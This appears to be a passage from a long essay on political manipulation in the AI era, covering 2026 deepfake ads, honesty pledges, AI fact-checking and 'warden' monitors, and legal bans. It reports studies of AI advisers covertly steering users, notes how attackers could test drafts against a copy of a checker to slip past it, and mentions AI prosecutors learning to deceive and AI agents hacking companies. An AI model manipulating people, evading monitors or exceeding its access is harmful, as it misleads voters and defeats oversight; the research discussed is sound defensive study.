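Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a Senate candidate in Georgia made a promise about deepfakes that his rival did not match. A year before the vote, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican, had released a deepfake of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff. The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* asked the leading campaigns whether they would promise not to use deepfakes that invented opponents' words or actions to mislead voters. Its article *Ossoff pledges not to use deepfake campaign videos, while Collins digs in* (2025) reports that only Ossoff's campaign gave a plain yes. Collins's campaign said it would keep using "all methods permissible under the law".

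Ossoff's promise did not protect him. By October a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate) was running unlabelled deepfakes of him having beauty treatments, and he demanded that it take them down. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes similar attacks in several other states. A Texas advertisement by Ken Paxton's campaign showed his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, scribbling on a Bible and reciting invented scripture.

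Ossoff promised restraint regardless of what his rivals did, so they had nothing to gain by showing restraint in return. A conditional promise would have given them a reason to, but it would also have committed him to deceiving voters if they refused, or at least to threatening to. Candidates could have avoided this problem with a pledge like Brown and Warren's, in which each promised to pay a charity whenever an ally ran a deepfake. That would also have covered the super PAC.

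Democrats as a group did not respond with an equal number of AI advertisements. In September 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 political advertisements made or altered with AI. Republican candidates and their supporters had sponsored 80% of them, and pro-Democratic sponsors 11%. The imbalance in spending had grown slightly since May, when it should have shrunk if Democrats had been copying their opponents. By 11 October the count had reached 220 advertisements, costing $137 million.

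These figures are about AI, which isn't the same as manipulation. One of the Republican advertisements in New York shows an obviously fictional scene, in which the Tooth Fairy can't afford to give children money. Democrats may also have avoided AI because their voters dislike it, and the project missed many advertisements, by its own account. Still, candidates had options besides retaliation. Walker (2026) reports in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that some turned to lawyers, and Talarico had earlier tried to get the Texas legislature to ban deepfakes from campaigns.

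In some contests, both sides used AI against each other. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes a Republican primary in Kentucky where supporters of Congressman Thomas Massie used AI to show his challenger abandoning Donald Trump in a foxhole, while the other side made AI advertisements about Massie. A Democratic candidate in Texas named Crockett used AI in an advertisement to make a crowd look bigger. This would not have broken a promise like Ossoff's, which covered only false portrayals of opponents, but it would have broken a pledge that the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler put to the 2024 presidential candidates. One of the pledge's four terms, which Nover lists in *I pledge allegiance against AI*, forbids candidates to use AI to misrepresent what they themselves have done or said.

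An outside group can give a candidate a reason to promise honesty even if the rival refuses. In late August 2026, a bipartisan group called Wisconsin Business Leaders for Democracy asked both candidates for governor to pledge not to knowingly spread falsehoods about the electoral process and to accept the result. The Democrat, David Crowley, signed. The Republican, Tom Tiffany, did not, and the group then endorsed Crowley, as Truthout's *Tom Tiffany, GOP Candidate for WI Governor, Refuses to Sign Pro-Democracy Pledge* (2026) reports. Such an endorsement rewards a candidate for promising restraint, without anyone having to retaliate. But a candidate who signed and then lied would lose the benefit only if the group noticed and said so before the vote.

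### Do honest communities grow?

Alexander's *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* argues that rules can also spread without formal agreements. In his account, people who want honest discussion find each other and exclude those who abuse it. Others see that these communities are better places to think and argue, and follow the rules so that they can join. Manipulators then have to reform or lose ground. He applies the rules most strictly to insiders, because a member who lies while claiming to be honest does more harm than an outsider whom nobody there believes.

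Alexander also thinks a weak norm against lying already exists in politics. His example is a Republican who said a Democrat had supported Obama's economic policies 97% of the time. The number was real, but it covered every vote, not only economic ones. Alexander sees it as a good sign that the Republican misused a real statistic instead of inventing one, and he wants honest people to build on the norm by condemning distortions like this too.

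The 2026 deepfakes suggest that this norm can weaken, since Paxton's advertisement made up both the scene and the words. But it has not disappeared. A super PAC in Michigan showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed playing a board game with cards that read "Death to America", and Solender reports that it defended the advertisement as "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements". People who saw nothing wrong with invention would be unlikely to offer that defence.

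The argument from growing communities doesn't show that members will be honest when they persuade outsiders. People join an honest community because they enjoy its conversations, and they could enjoy them just as much while manipulating everyone outside it. The community's rules therefore have to cover how members treat outsiders, who can't easily report a breach.

A community that wants to stay honest also has to put up with some unpleasantness, so it may be a mistake to expect pleasant communities to be honest. Opposing lawyers follow the same rules of evidence while trying to destroy each other's case. Scientists who publicly attack a bad study help their field but may lose friends. Where everyone prizes kindness, members may hesitate to accuse a charming colleague of lying, which makes cheating easier. Alexander partly anticipates this when he says that punishing the occasional cheat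 seems to be a large part of keeping a norm alive. The reply is still a useful correction to his picture of people joining because everyone is nice.

Growth may also be too slow. A community that began with a tenth of the public and grew by 5% a year would need about 33 years to reach half, and a contest over the long-run future might end sooner. Alexander concedes that his approach needs some existing level of civilisation, and that Jews who resisted the Nazis without violence did not fare well. He cites Gandhi and Martin Luther King as people who won without using every weapon, but they are a biased sample because movements that stayed honest and lost are easier to forget.

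### A truce the two campaigns could keep

The supporters and opponents of the ombudsman could borrow the best features of these agreements. They would need a rule narrow enough for both to recognise a breach, such as a ban on invented people and invented testimony. The rule should cover their allies' messages as well as their own, as the People's Pledge did, with some allowance for messages that a rival might have planted.

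Detecting breaches would be the hardest part. Brown and Warren could watch each other's allies on television, but nobody outside a private conversation sees what a chatbot tells a voter. The campaigns could let each other's testers pose as voters. If one conversation in a thousand contained an invented witness, 1,000 test conversations would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 3,000 would have a 95% chance. AI could hold these conversations cheaply. A single breach might be an accident, so the first should probably lead to a public correction and only later ones to a penalty.

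To deal with the last round, each campaign could give a deposit to someone both trust, who would hold it until some months after the vote. A campaign that lied in the final week could still lose its deposit, so neither side would need to deter the other by threatening to lie to voters too. In the model, cheating is worth 5 points, so if testers caught half of all cheating, each deposit would have to be worth more than 10 points of support to the campaign that paid it.

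The opponents would sign only if they expected to do at least as well under the truce as without it. If they knew the full audit would lose them the vote, they would refuse, as the SVP refused the Swiss code. Even if they signed, the supporters could still send their one-sentence leaflet about the six improved laws, because it contains no invented people, and the two sides would probably never agree on which omissions were misleading.

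## Can tools that protect the audience remove the advantage of manipulation?

The ombudsman's supporters can help voters resist manipulation without anyone's permission, whereas a truce requires their opponents' agreement and a ban requires someone with the power to enforce it. They can do this with defensive tools, which are techniques or systems that make an audience harder to manipulate, such as corrections, warnings or AIs that check claims.

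In the worked example, a manipulator takes 10 points, and manipulation is no longer worthwhile once tools cut that to less than 5. A weaker tool would still help an honest side. If it cut the amount to 6 points, the rival would keep manipulating, but the honest side would end up at −9 instead of −13, only one point worse off than if it had manipulated too.

Trials of these tools measure beliefs and choices, not votes, so they give only a rough idea of whether a tool would meet this condition.

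### Corrections by AI

An AI can try to talk people out of a false belief after they have adopted it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when there were few facts to argue with. The 1,514 participants already suspected a conspiracy. Some discussed their theory with a Gemini model, which argued against it for about seven minutes. Others read a list of 15 checked facts, or debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

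In both experiments, the conversation about the theory lowered belief in it by about 7 points out of 100 compared with the conversation about pets. The list of facts lowered it by only about 1 point. After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on evidence than it does with older theories and more often urged caution, asked questions and recommended credible sources.

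The evidence on whether this lasts is mixed. Two months later, people who had discussed their theory about the first attempt on Trump's life were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt. But a month after the Kirk experiment, the same treatment had made no clear difference to beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church.

Seven points is roughly half of what an AI gained by promoting conspiracy theories in the truth-constraint experiments. If corrections worked equally well on beliefs that a manipulator had just planted, they might come close to halving its gain, but only if everyone it had misled took part. Costello and colleagues say that getting people to engage is a substantial challenge. The correcting model can also be wrong, and in 34 conversations it told people that Kirk had not been murdered.

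### Warnings and labels

One way to protect an audience is to warn people before a manipulator reaches them, which the psychologist William McGuire compared to vaccination in 1961. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains his idea that a weakened argument against someone's view alerts them to the threat and gets them to prepare a reply.

A short warning can reduce how much AI changes people's political views. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that tried to change their minds. Beforehand, some of them read that AI models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in their views by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. Telling people which side the model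 would take made no further measurable difference.

A 48% cut would reduce the manipulator's gain in the worked example from 10 points to 5.2, so manipulation would still be just worthwhile. Participants gave their final answers straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the protection lasts. The warning also seems to reduce persuasion in general. Its effect did not differ significantly across topics and methods, including factual arguments and emotional appeals, so it would probably make an honest campaign's chatbot less persuasive too.

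Labels that disclose a message's origin do much less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, which moved their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The effect did not differ significantly between messages attributed to an expert AI model, messages attributed to a human policy expert, and unlabeled messages. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes a similar result for social media, where labels on synthetic posts changed people's beliefs about AI's involvement but had little effect on engagement.

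This is unsurprising, because knowing that a machine wrote an argument is no reason to think the argument is bad. The successful warning was that the model might have a motive and might leave things out.

### Notes on social media

The platform X lets volunteers write notes on posts they think are misleading. It shows a note to everyone once enough volunteers, including some who usually disagree with each other, have rated it helpful. The University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* reports, from an analysis of more than 431 million reposts, that a note reduced a misleading post's later spread by 61% on average.

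Notes this effective would be enough if they appeared immediately, but they can halve a post's total spread only if they appear before about 18% of that spread has happened. *The trust consensus paradox*, by the disinformation research group ISD, found a median delay of more than 15 hours, while posts get most of their views in the first few hours. During two American hurricanes in 2024, only 10% of the popular false claims that ISD sampled received a visible note.

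Delay may also explain conflicting evidence. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that a group of researchers estimated that notes reduced spread by 61%, but found in a later analysis that notes had no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both results could be right if most people see a post before its note.

AI can at least produce more notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported 86% growth in the number of notes shown on X, mostly on posts where no human had proposed one. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that raters judged 1.1% of one AI writer's notes unhelpful, compared with 4.1% of human notes. But fewer of the AI's notes reached the public, partly because it submitted them later, so they received fewer ratings.

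Notes do more to limit the damage from a post than to change its author's later behavior. The University of Rochester describes a study of 264,600 posts, in which authors were 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public than if only contributors could see it. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no measurable change in what authors posted afterwards. A campaign that deleted one misleading post because of a note would probably go on to write another.

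### Assistants that watch the conversation

In a private conversation with a chatbot, where notes cannot help, a second AI could watch and warn the user. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens* with 120 people, who made decisions such as which job candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In half of the tasks, their AI adviser secretly pushed a bad option. It succeeded 65% of the time when people were alone with it, and 30% when a second model, the "warden", could send them private advice but could not block the adviser's messages.

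A simpler alert had a smaller effect. In Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), *AI Watchdog*, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes manipulated them, for example by flattering them or praising a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than the alternative. For some participants, a cartoon dog barked when it detected a trick. This lowered the rate at which they followed the manipulative suggestions from 72% to 54%. Making people write a reply to the dog before continuing did not help further.

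Briefing people on the tricks in advance had no significant effect, which seems to conflict with the success of Orchinik and Rand's warning. But the experiment had only about 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. People may also be more ready to defend themselves when arguing about politics than when choosing a hotel.

The strongest result comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. Without help, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim. An interface that marked manipulative replies, highlighted the wording and named the likely motive cut the shift to 3.3 points.

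But the interface got its information from the manipulator's own plan, which no real rival would share. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, an AI classifier barely agreed with two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. Their result therefore shows what people could do with an almost perfect detector, which nobody has.

All three trials measured the effect during or just after the conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues point out that people get used to repeated warnings, so the benefit could shrink in daily use.

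### How many people would need the tools?

A tool protects only the people who use it, so its overall effect depends on how many do. The table shows what share of the audience would have to use each tool to halve a manipulator's total gain, if everyone were equally easy to manipulate.

| Tool | Cut in influence among users | Share of the audience that would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels drawn from the manipulator's plan (Smith and colleagues) | 78% | 64% |
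| Warden (Wachowiak and colleagues) | 54% | 93% |
| Warning in advance (Orchinik and Rand) | 48% | Everyone would not be quite enough |
| Barking dog (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | 25% | Everyone would not be enough |

The figures for the warden and the dog may be too pessimistic, because some people would have chosen the manipulator's option anyway. Using the warning and the warden together would cut the manipulator's influence by 76% if each still removed the same share as it does alone. Nobody has tested this combination, and their effects may overlap, since both make people wary.

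The people most at risk may also be the least likely to use a protective tool. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that participants who trusted AI more followed more of the manipulative suggestions, and people who trust AI have little reason to install a program that flags manipulation by AI. Suppose 64% of the audience has the near-perfect labels, but the other 36% are twice as easy to manipulate. The manipulator's total gain then falls by only 37%, to 6.3 points, so manipulation still gives an advantage.

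An honest campaign could reduce this problem by asking phone makers or chat services to include a checker by default. It would need those companies' consent, but not its rivals'.

### Must the checker be as clever as the manipulator?

The manipulators in these trials had not practised against the tools, as a determined rival would. Paul Christiano, who proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, argued in an online discussion with Wei Dai that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. In his clearest example, an attacker's AI writes many messages and sends the one it predicts will manipulate the target best. A defender with an equally good AI can predict that message's effect just as well, and can then block it or explain its error.

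If the attacker has a better model, the defender will misjudge some harmful messages as harmless. An attacker with a copy of the defender's checker can also test drafts on it and send only those that pass. Even if only one draft in fifty passed, an AI could write fifty more in minutes.

So far, a moderate gap in ability seems to matter less than this suggests. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which AI models played the users. Manipulators succeeded in 34.7% of cases without a warden, 13.5% with a warden much weaker than the manipulator and 10.8% with an equally capable one. But each task had an appropriate decision, such as hiring the stronger candidate, so a weak warden may have noticed bad advice without understanding how the manipulation worked. It could not rely on this in a debate about what people owe to future generations, where no answer is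 set in advance as the appropriate one.

Dai's main worry was an attack that looks like an ordinary conversation about what is right. Suppose the ombudsman's opponents have an AI draft a hundred letters about future people, each of which a sincere person might have written, and send a voter the one most likely to persuade that voter. The voter's assistant may be able to tell which way this reasonable letter will push the voter, but it cannot see the 99 that the opponents rejected.

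Christiano accepted that his argument becomes less clear when nobody can tell manipulation from deliberation. He suggested that a defender would eventually notice that the errors kept pushing in the same direction. But every letter from sincere opponents of the ombudsman would also push in one direction, so an assistant that treated a consistent direction as a sign of manipulation would flag them too.

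Dai considered a filter that learns what each person would naturally say and flags anything unexpected. Someone who had honestly changed their mind would then look as if an attacker had manipulated them. Dai feared that moral progress would come to depend more on the filters' predictions than on what people thought.

### True statements that mislead

Checking claims works better against invention than against omission. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, studied this with AI models that played job applicants, insurance claimants and used-car sellers. Each tried to impress another model, which could check some of its claims but had to pay for each check. They then compared this game with two extreme versions, using Grok 4.1 Fast as the persuader and GPT-5 mini as the judge:

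- When the judge could check nothing, the persuader invented and exaggerated much more.
- When the judge could see the truth about anything the persuader chose to disclose, fabrication mostly disappeared. The persuader left out unfavourable facts instead.

The judge was most accurate when it could check everything disclosed and least accurate when it could check nothing. With less checking, it also became more likely to reject true claims. A good checking system can therefore help honest advocates both by exposing lies and by making it safer to believe the truth.

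The study also complicates Christiano's argument, because skill at persuading did not guarantee skill at judging. Kimi K2 was among the best persuaders but a poor judge, while Gemini 3 Flash was the best judge but a weak persuader. Some models did not fit this pattern, such as GPT-4.1 mini, which was poor at both. Still, a defender who only matched a rival's model might get one that is good at deceiving people but bad at detecting deception.

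An assistant could notice what the one-sentence message about the ombudsman's six improved laws leaves out only if it asked what happened to the other four and someone had published the answer. The honest campaign can help by putting the full audit where voters' assistants will find it. Omissions from a moral argument are harder to identify, because almost any consideration might be relevant.

A tool that checks for flattery, guilt-tripping or false urgency would miss a careful selection of accurate facts. Akbulut and colleagues point to experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI swayed voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

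### When suspicion spreads to the truth

People who learn to expect manipulation may also stop believing honest messages. On X, users can ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether a post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that Grok plainly judged true or false, and found that it judged 51% of them true. If Grok was usually right, about half of the posts that people doubted enough to ask about were accurate. Systems built to attach corrections do little to help someone who wrongly doubts a true claim.

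Checking assistants also raise false alarms. In the trial by Wachowiak and colleagues, the warden made honest advisers 8.6 percentage points less successful at guiding people to the appropriate decision. In the hiring task, it too often wrongly flagged a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. It might do the same with a campaign letter that weighed six improved laws against a lost hospital.

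Other evidence is more reassuring. The warning tested by Orchinik and Rand did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments, which found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. However, most of the evidence on inoculation comes from static media rather than conversations.

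Tools that protect the audience can make manipulation more tempting if they also make people doubt honest evidence. In the earlier model of advocates who want the right values to win, tools that cut a lone manipulator's chance of winning to 0.8 raised the confidence an advocate needs before manipulating an honest rival from about 81% to about 92%. But if the same tools make people doubt honest evidence, so that the right side's chance in an honest contest falls from 0.75 to 0.65, the threshold drops to 75%, which is lower than it was without the tools.

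### Who runs the filter?

Whoever decides what counts as manipulation can influence everyone who relies on that decision. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, discussed this danger in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which also proposed many of the defences that researchers have tried since. Her suggestions included:

- AI systems that identify manipulative content, so that people can filter it out
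- certificates for truthful AI models, and benchmarks to measure truthfulness
- a browser extension that rewrites text and video to keep the ideas but remove the charisma and rhetoric
- an AI tutor that reasons well
- tests to prove that a speaker is human, and training in critical thinking, though she doubted that these would scale well

By 2026 researchers had built prototypes of the warden and the barking dog, which both detect manipulation, but the barking dog has run only on a test website. Wachowiak and colleagues also released a benchmark that compares wardens. None of these trials involved a certificate of truthfulness, a rhetoric remover or a tutor. The short warning worked better than Barnes's doubts about critical thinking would suggest, at least for the length of a conversation.

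Barnes thought there was probably a "point of no return", after which those who control persuasive AI could take over any attempt to guarantee truthful AI and make it serve their own ends. People would therefore need to adopt trustworthy filters before persuasion became too powerful. If an honest group waits until manipulation is obviously winning, its rivals may already control the filters.

A filter can also end up persuading people without anyone planning it. In Barnes's pessimistic picture of the world five years on, technology companies automatically add "context" to posts and train the system on how well its replies counter disinformation. She thought this would end up being much like training it to persuade people of whatever the authorities believed. AI-written notes on X are a little like this, but human volunteers still decide which notes appear by rating whether they are helpful,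 which is a safer goal than changing readers' minds.

A small bias in a popular filter could decide a contest. If the warden's false alarms had all fallen on one campaign, that campaign would have lost 8.6 points, almost as much as the 10 points a manipulator takes in the worked example. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden might flag some value systems more readily than others. An outside auditor could test for this by giving the warden pairs of messages that use the same methods to argue for opposite sides, then comparing how often it raises an alarm for each side.

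It also helps if the company that makes a chatbot does not run the tool that checks it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built their checker on a model that anyone can download, partly so that future versions could run on a user's own device. The ombudsman campaign could pay for a tool like this, but it should leave control of the tool to someone its opponents also trust.

If people choose their own filters, though, many may choose ones that match their views. Barnes expected fear of manipulation to give people a reason to shield themselves and their children from anything that didn't match their ideology. Such a filter would block the campaign's honest letter and its audit, as well as its opponents' invented patients.

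## Can manipulation be banned, and who would enforce the ban?

A ban would punish manipulators instead of trying to protect their audience. If enforcers catch one breach in ten, the penalty must be worth 50 points of support to cancel the 5 points a manipulator gains in the worked example. If they catch one in a hundred, it must be worth 500, which is more support than any campaign has to lose.

Mistakes make this harder, because a group gains less from being honest if enforcers may punish it anyway. The table assumes that enforcers catch one manipulator in ten.

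| Honest groups punished by mistake | Penalty needed, in points | Average loss to an honest group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| 2% | 62.5 | 1.25 |
| 5% | 100 | 5 |
| 8% | 250 | 20 |
| 10% | No penalty would work | – |

With an error rate of 8%, both sides would stay honest but lose an average of 20 points each. They would do better without a ban, since mutual manipulation leaves each at −8. A ban therefore suits conduct that enforcers can identify reliably.

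A manipulator that wins may also escape punishment. In the earlier model, a lone manipulator wins nine times in ten. If winning lets it shut down the investigation, a one in ten chance of being caught becomes a one in a hundred chance of being punished, and the penalty needed to deter it rises to 500 points again. Enforcers must therefore either be independent of the winner or act before the vote.

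A weak ban could still help in an assurance game, where each side prefers not to manipulate as long as the other doesn't. The ban would only have to convince each side that the other will probably hold back.

### Punishment by law or by rivals

Alexander made a case for organised punishment in *Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). He banned some commenters on his blog for trying to shame others for promiscuity, but he would have let them argue politely that society ought to shame promiscuous people.

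Alexander's best example is libel. A court that applies a libel law and a gang that beats up anyone who insults its members may both want to stop libel, but only the law tells people in advance what they may not say. He also expects organised punishment to be rarer, because many people must agree to it, while a single angry person can start a fight. He treats this as a minimum standard and rejects the idea that whatever is legal must be right.

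On this view, the ombudsman campaign may lobby for a law against invented witnesses, but it may not invent witnesses in the meantime. This gives another option to the activist from the Facebook quarrel, who thought the only choices were to use every tactic or lose.

The argument has a gap that a commenter, Eric Rall, noticed in Alexander's comparison of taxation with theft. Taxation does less damage per dollar than theft, but governments can take far more than thieves could, so Rall was unsure which does more damage in total. Similarly, a ban on manipulation would reach every speaker in the country. Manipulators may also have already won over the majority that passes it.

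### Loewenstein's militant democracy

Loewenstein, a German legal scholar who had emigrated to the United States, argued in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937) that democracies should use the law to restrict fascist methods. He rejected the kind of remedy Chakhotin had tried in Hesse. He thought democracy was "utterly incapable of meeting an emotional attack by an emotional counter-attack", because constitutional government appeals to reason.

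He saw fascism as a technique for gaining power, with no real ideology behind it. He admitted that ideas survive suppression, as socialism had survived a German ban from 1878 to 1890. But he knew of no evidence that a technique could survive once its opponents recognised and fought it.

In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, Loewenstein (1937) surveyed the laws that European democracies had passed. Many dealt with things a police officer could see, such as party uniforms, private armies and weapons. Others went further, such as those in Czechoslovakia and Finland that banned spreading false rumours.

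Finland was his best case. Its government had suppressed the Communists, and it used the same laws against the semi-fascist Lapua movement when it turned to terror and then rebellion, and the country remained a democracy.

Loewenstein's other cases are less encouraging. In May 1933 the Austrian chancellor, Engelbert Dollfuss, outlawed subversive movements of every kind. Nine months later he crushed the Socialists, who were loyal to the constitution, and set up a one-party state. In Estonia, President Päts used emergency powers to stop a fascist coup. Loewenstein expected him to restore democracy soon, but Päts kept opposition parties banned until the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940.

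Loewenstein admitted that the line between slander and fair criticism was "exceedingly dim". France was considering a press law under which someone who published a malicious statement about a public figure might have to pay damages even after proving it true. He accepted such risks because he thought the alternative was fascism, and ended by recommending a "disciplined" or even "authoritarian" democracy. In *Democracy constrained or militant*, Croce (2024) argues that Loewenstein's model can itself damage democracy. e-flux's *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US* summarises an essay in which the historian Udi Greenberg traces the model's influence on the American government during the Second World War, when officials held Japanese Americans and thousands of Latin Americans in camps.

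### The European Union's ban

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulation by AI. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), applies only if a case meets four conditions at once, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain. The ombudsman's opponents, who sent voters AI-written letters about patients who never existed, would meet most of them:

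- **Someone sells or uses an AI system.** The ban covers both the company that supplies the system and the campaign that uses it. It does not cover letters that people write themselves. A supporter who uses AI in a purely personal capacity has no duties as a user, but a volunteer acting for the campaign does.
- **The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.** Invented patients are plainly deceptive. Nobody has to intend the deception, so the ban can also reach a system that learned to deceive because deception worked, as the AI prosecutors did in the Old Bailey experiment.
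- **The technique materially distorts behaviour.** It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A voter who changes sides because of an invented death probably qualifies.
- **The result is significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it.** The harm may fall on the person deceived or on others.

Most political manipulation would probably not meet the last condition, significant harm. The Commission names physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main kinds, and a voter who turns against the ombudsman suffers none of these directly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* similarly says that political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm.

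The campaign could argue that the letters defeated a good proposal, and that people later suffered from laws the ombudsman would have delayed. It would need to show a plausible causal link from the letters, through a national vote, to that harm. The argument isn't hopeless, since the Commission lists elections among the sensitive contexts where false AI output could have serious consequences. But the Commission also wants regulators to read the bans narrowly, because they carry the highest fines.

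The European Commission has already considered a ban on AI-generated personas in political messaging, which would fit the invented patients more closely. Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) lists the idea in a footnote, among suggestions from the public that did not appear to meet the threshold for prohibition. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* criticizes the guidelines for lacking concrete examples about elections. The same group's *Intentionality Unlocked* points out that even microtargeted political advertising hardly fits the Act's narrow definitions of "high-risk" uses, which are legal but closely regulated.

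Religious persuasion would face the same test. A sect could meet all four conditions if its chatbot made lonely people dependent on it and persuaded them to give away their savings. A chatbot that won converts with false miracle stories, but did not harm their health or finances, probably would not.

The EU bans manipulation only when it harms people, and this condition also gives sincere manipulators an excuse. For example, the Commission would permit a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort. Advocates who are sure of their values will think of their own manipulation in much the same way.

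### Who enforces the European ban?

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller businesses, the limit is the lower of the two, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). A small firm with a turnover of €2 million would therefore pay at most €140,000, which a wealthy backer might treat as a campaign expense. Authorities can also order a company to correct or withdraw a system, generally within 15 working days, which is too slow to help against letters that arrive a week before a vote.

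The ban applied for 18 months before anyone could enforce it, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the EU's AI Office handles AI systems made by the company that built the underlying model, as well as those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others, which would include a campaign's own chatbot built on another company's model.

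Many countries were slow to prepare. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A ban can fail when it depends on local governments. Loewenstein described how Germany prohibited political uniforms for less than two months in 1932 and could not enforce even that short ban because its states had governments of different parties.

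The AI Office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit, and *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the EU was adding 38 people to the office. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

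The first real test of the EU's AI Act was an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, as reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The case did not involve persuasion, and lawyers dispute whether the Act covers even the hacking, so it may be years before anyone knows how the manipulation ban applies to a political campaign.

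### Lies in election campaigns

American courts have made it hard to punish false political speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for four justices that "the remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true." His opinion still allowed laws against fraud, perjury and impersonating officials.

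Ohio had gone further and let a state commission hear complaints about false campaign statements. In 2010 an anti-abortion group, the Susan B. Anthony List, planned a billboard accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. The group based this on his support for Barack Obama's health care law. Driehaus complained to the commission, and his lawyer threatened legal action against the billboard's owner, who then refused to display the message, although nobody had established that it was false. A federal appeals court struck down Ohio's law in 2016, partly because candidates could time complaints to hurt their opponents just before a vote. Any ban enforced early enough to affect an election can be misused in this way.

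The First Amendment has also limited deepfake laws. In 2024 California prohibited some materially deceptive AI content about candidates near elections. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law, and a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment.

South Australia has had a law on truth in political advertising since 1985. It prohibits electoral advertisements that present as fact a statement that is materially inaccurate and misleading. The state's Supreme Court upheld it in *Cameron v Becker* (1995). Prosecutions are rare, and the electoral commissioner mostly asks advertisers to withdraw or correct their claims. The maximum fine for an organisation has been A$25,000, too little to deter a well-funded campaign, so the law depends mainly on quick corrections and embarrassment. It would probably cover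 the invented patients if they appeared in an advertisement, but it would not cover the leaflet about six improved laws, because the leaflet's only sentence is accurate.

Britain has a penalty that comes closer to offsetting the gain from lying. Election law forbids knowingly or recklessly false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct, and a court can cancel the result. In 2010 the Labour MP Phil Woolas lost a seat he had won by 103 votes, after judges found that he had lied about his Liberal Democrat opponent. He could not stand again for three years. The penalty took away what he had gained, although Labour won the new election with a different candidate.

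The Welsh government promised in 2024 to legislate against deliberate deception by politicians. The bill it introduced in November 2025 provided for ministers to write the election rules on false or misleading statements of fact. Those rules would cover much more than statements about personal character, but politicians about to face voters would be writing the rules on what their challengers may say.

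### When conversion is a crime

Religion offers the closest precedent for a ban on manipulation about values, because missionaries also try to change what people think matters most, and no court can decide who is right. Greece made "proselytism" a crime in the 1930s, and most of the definition reads like a ban on manipulation. It covered attempts to undermine someone's religious beliefs through inducements or fraud, or by taking advantage of their inexperience, trust, need, low intellect or naivety.

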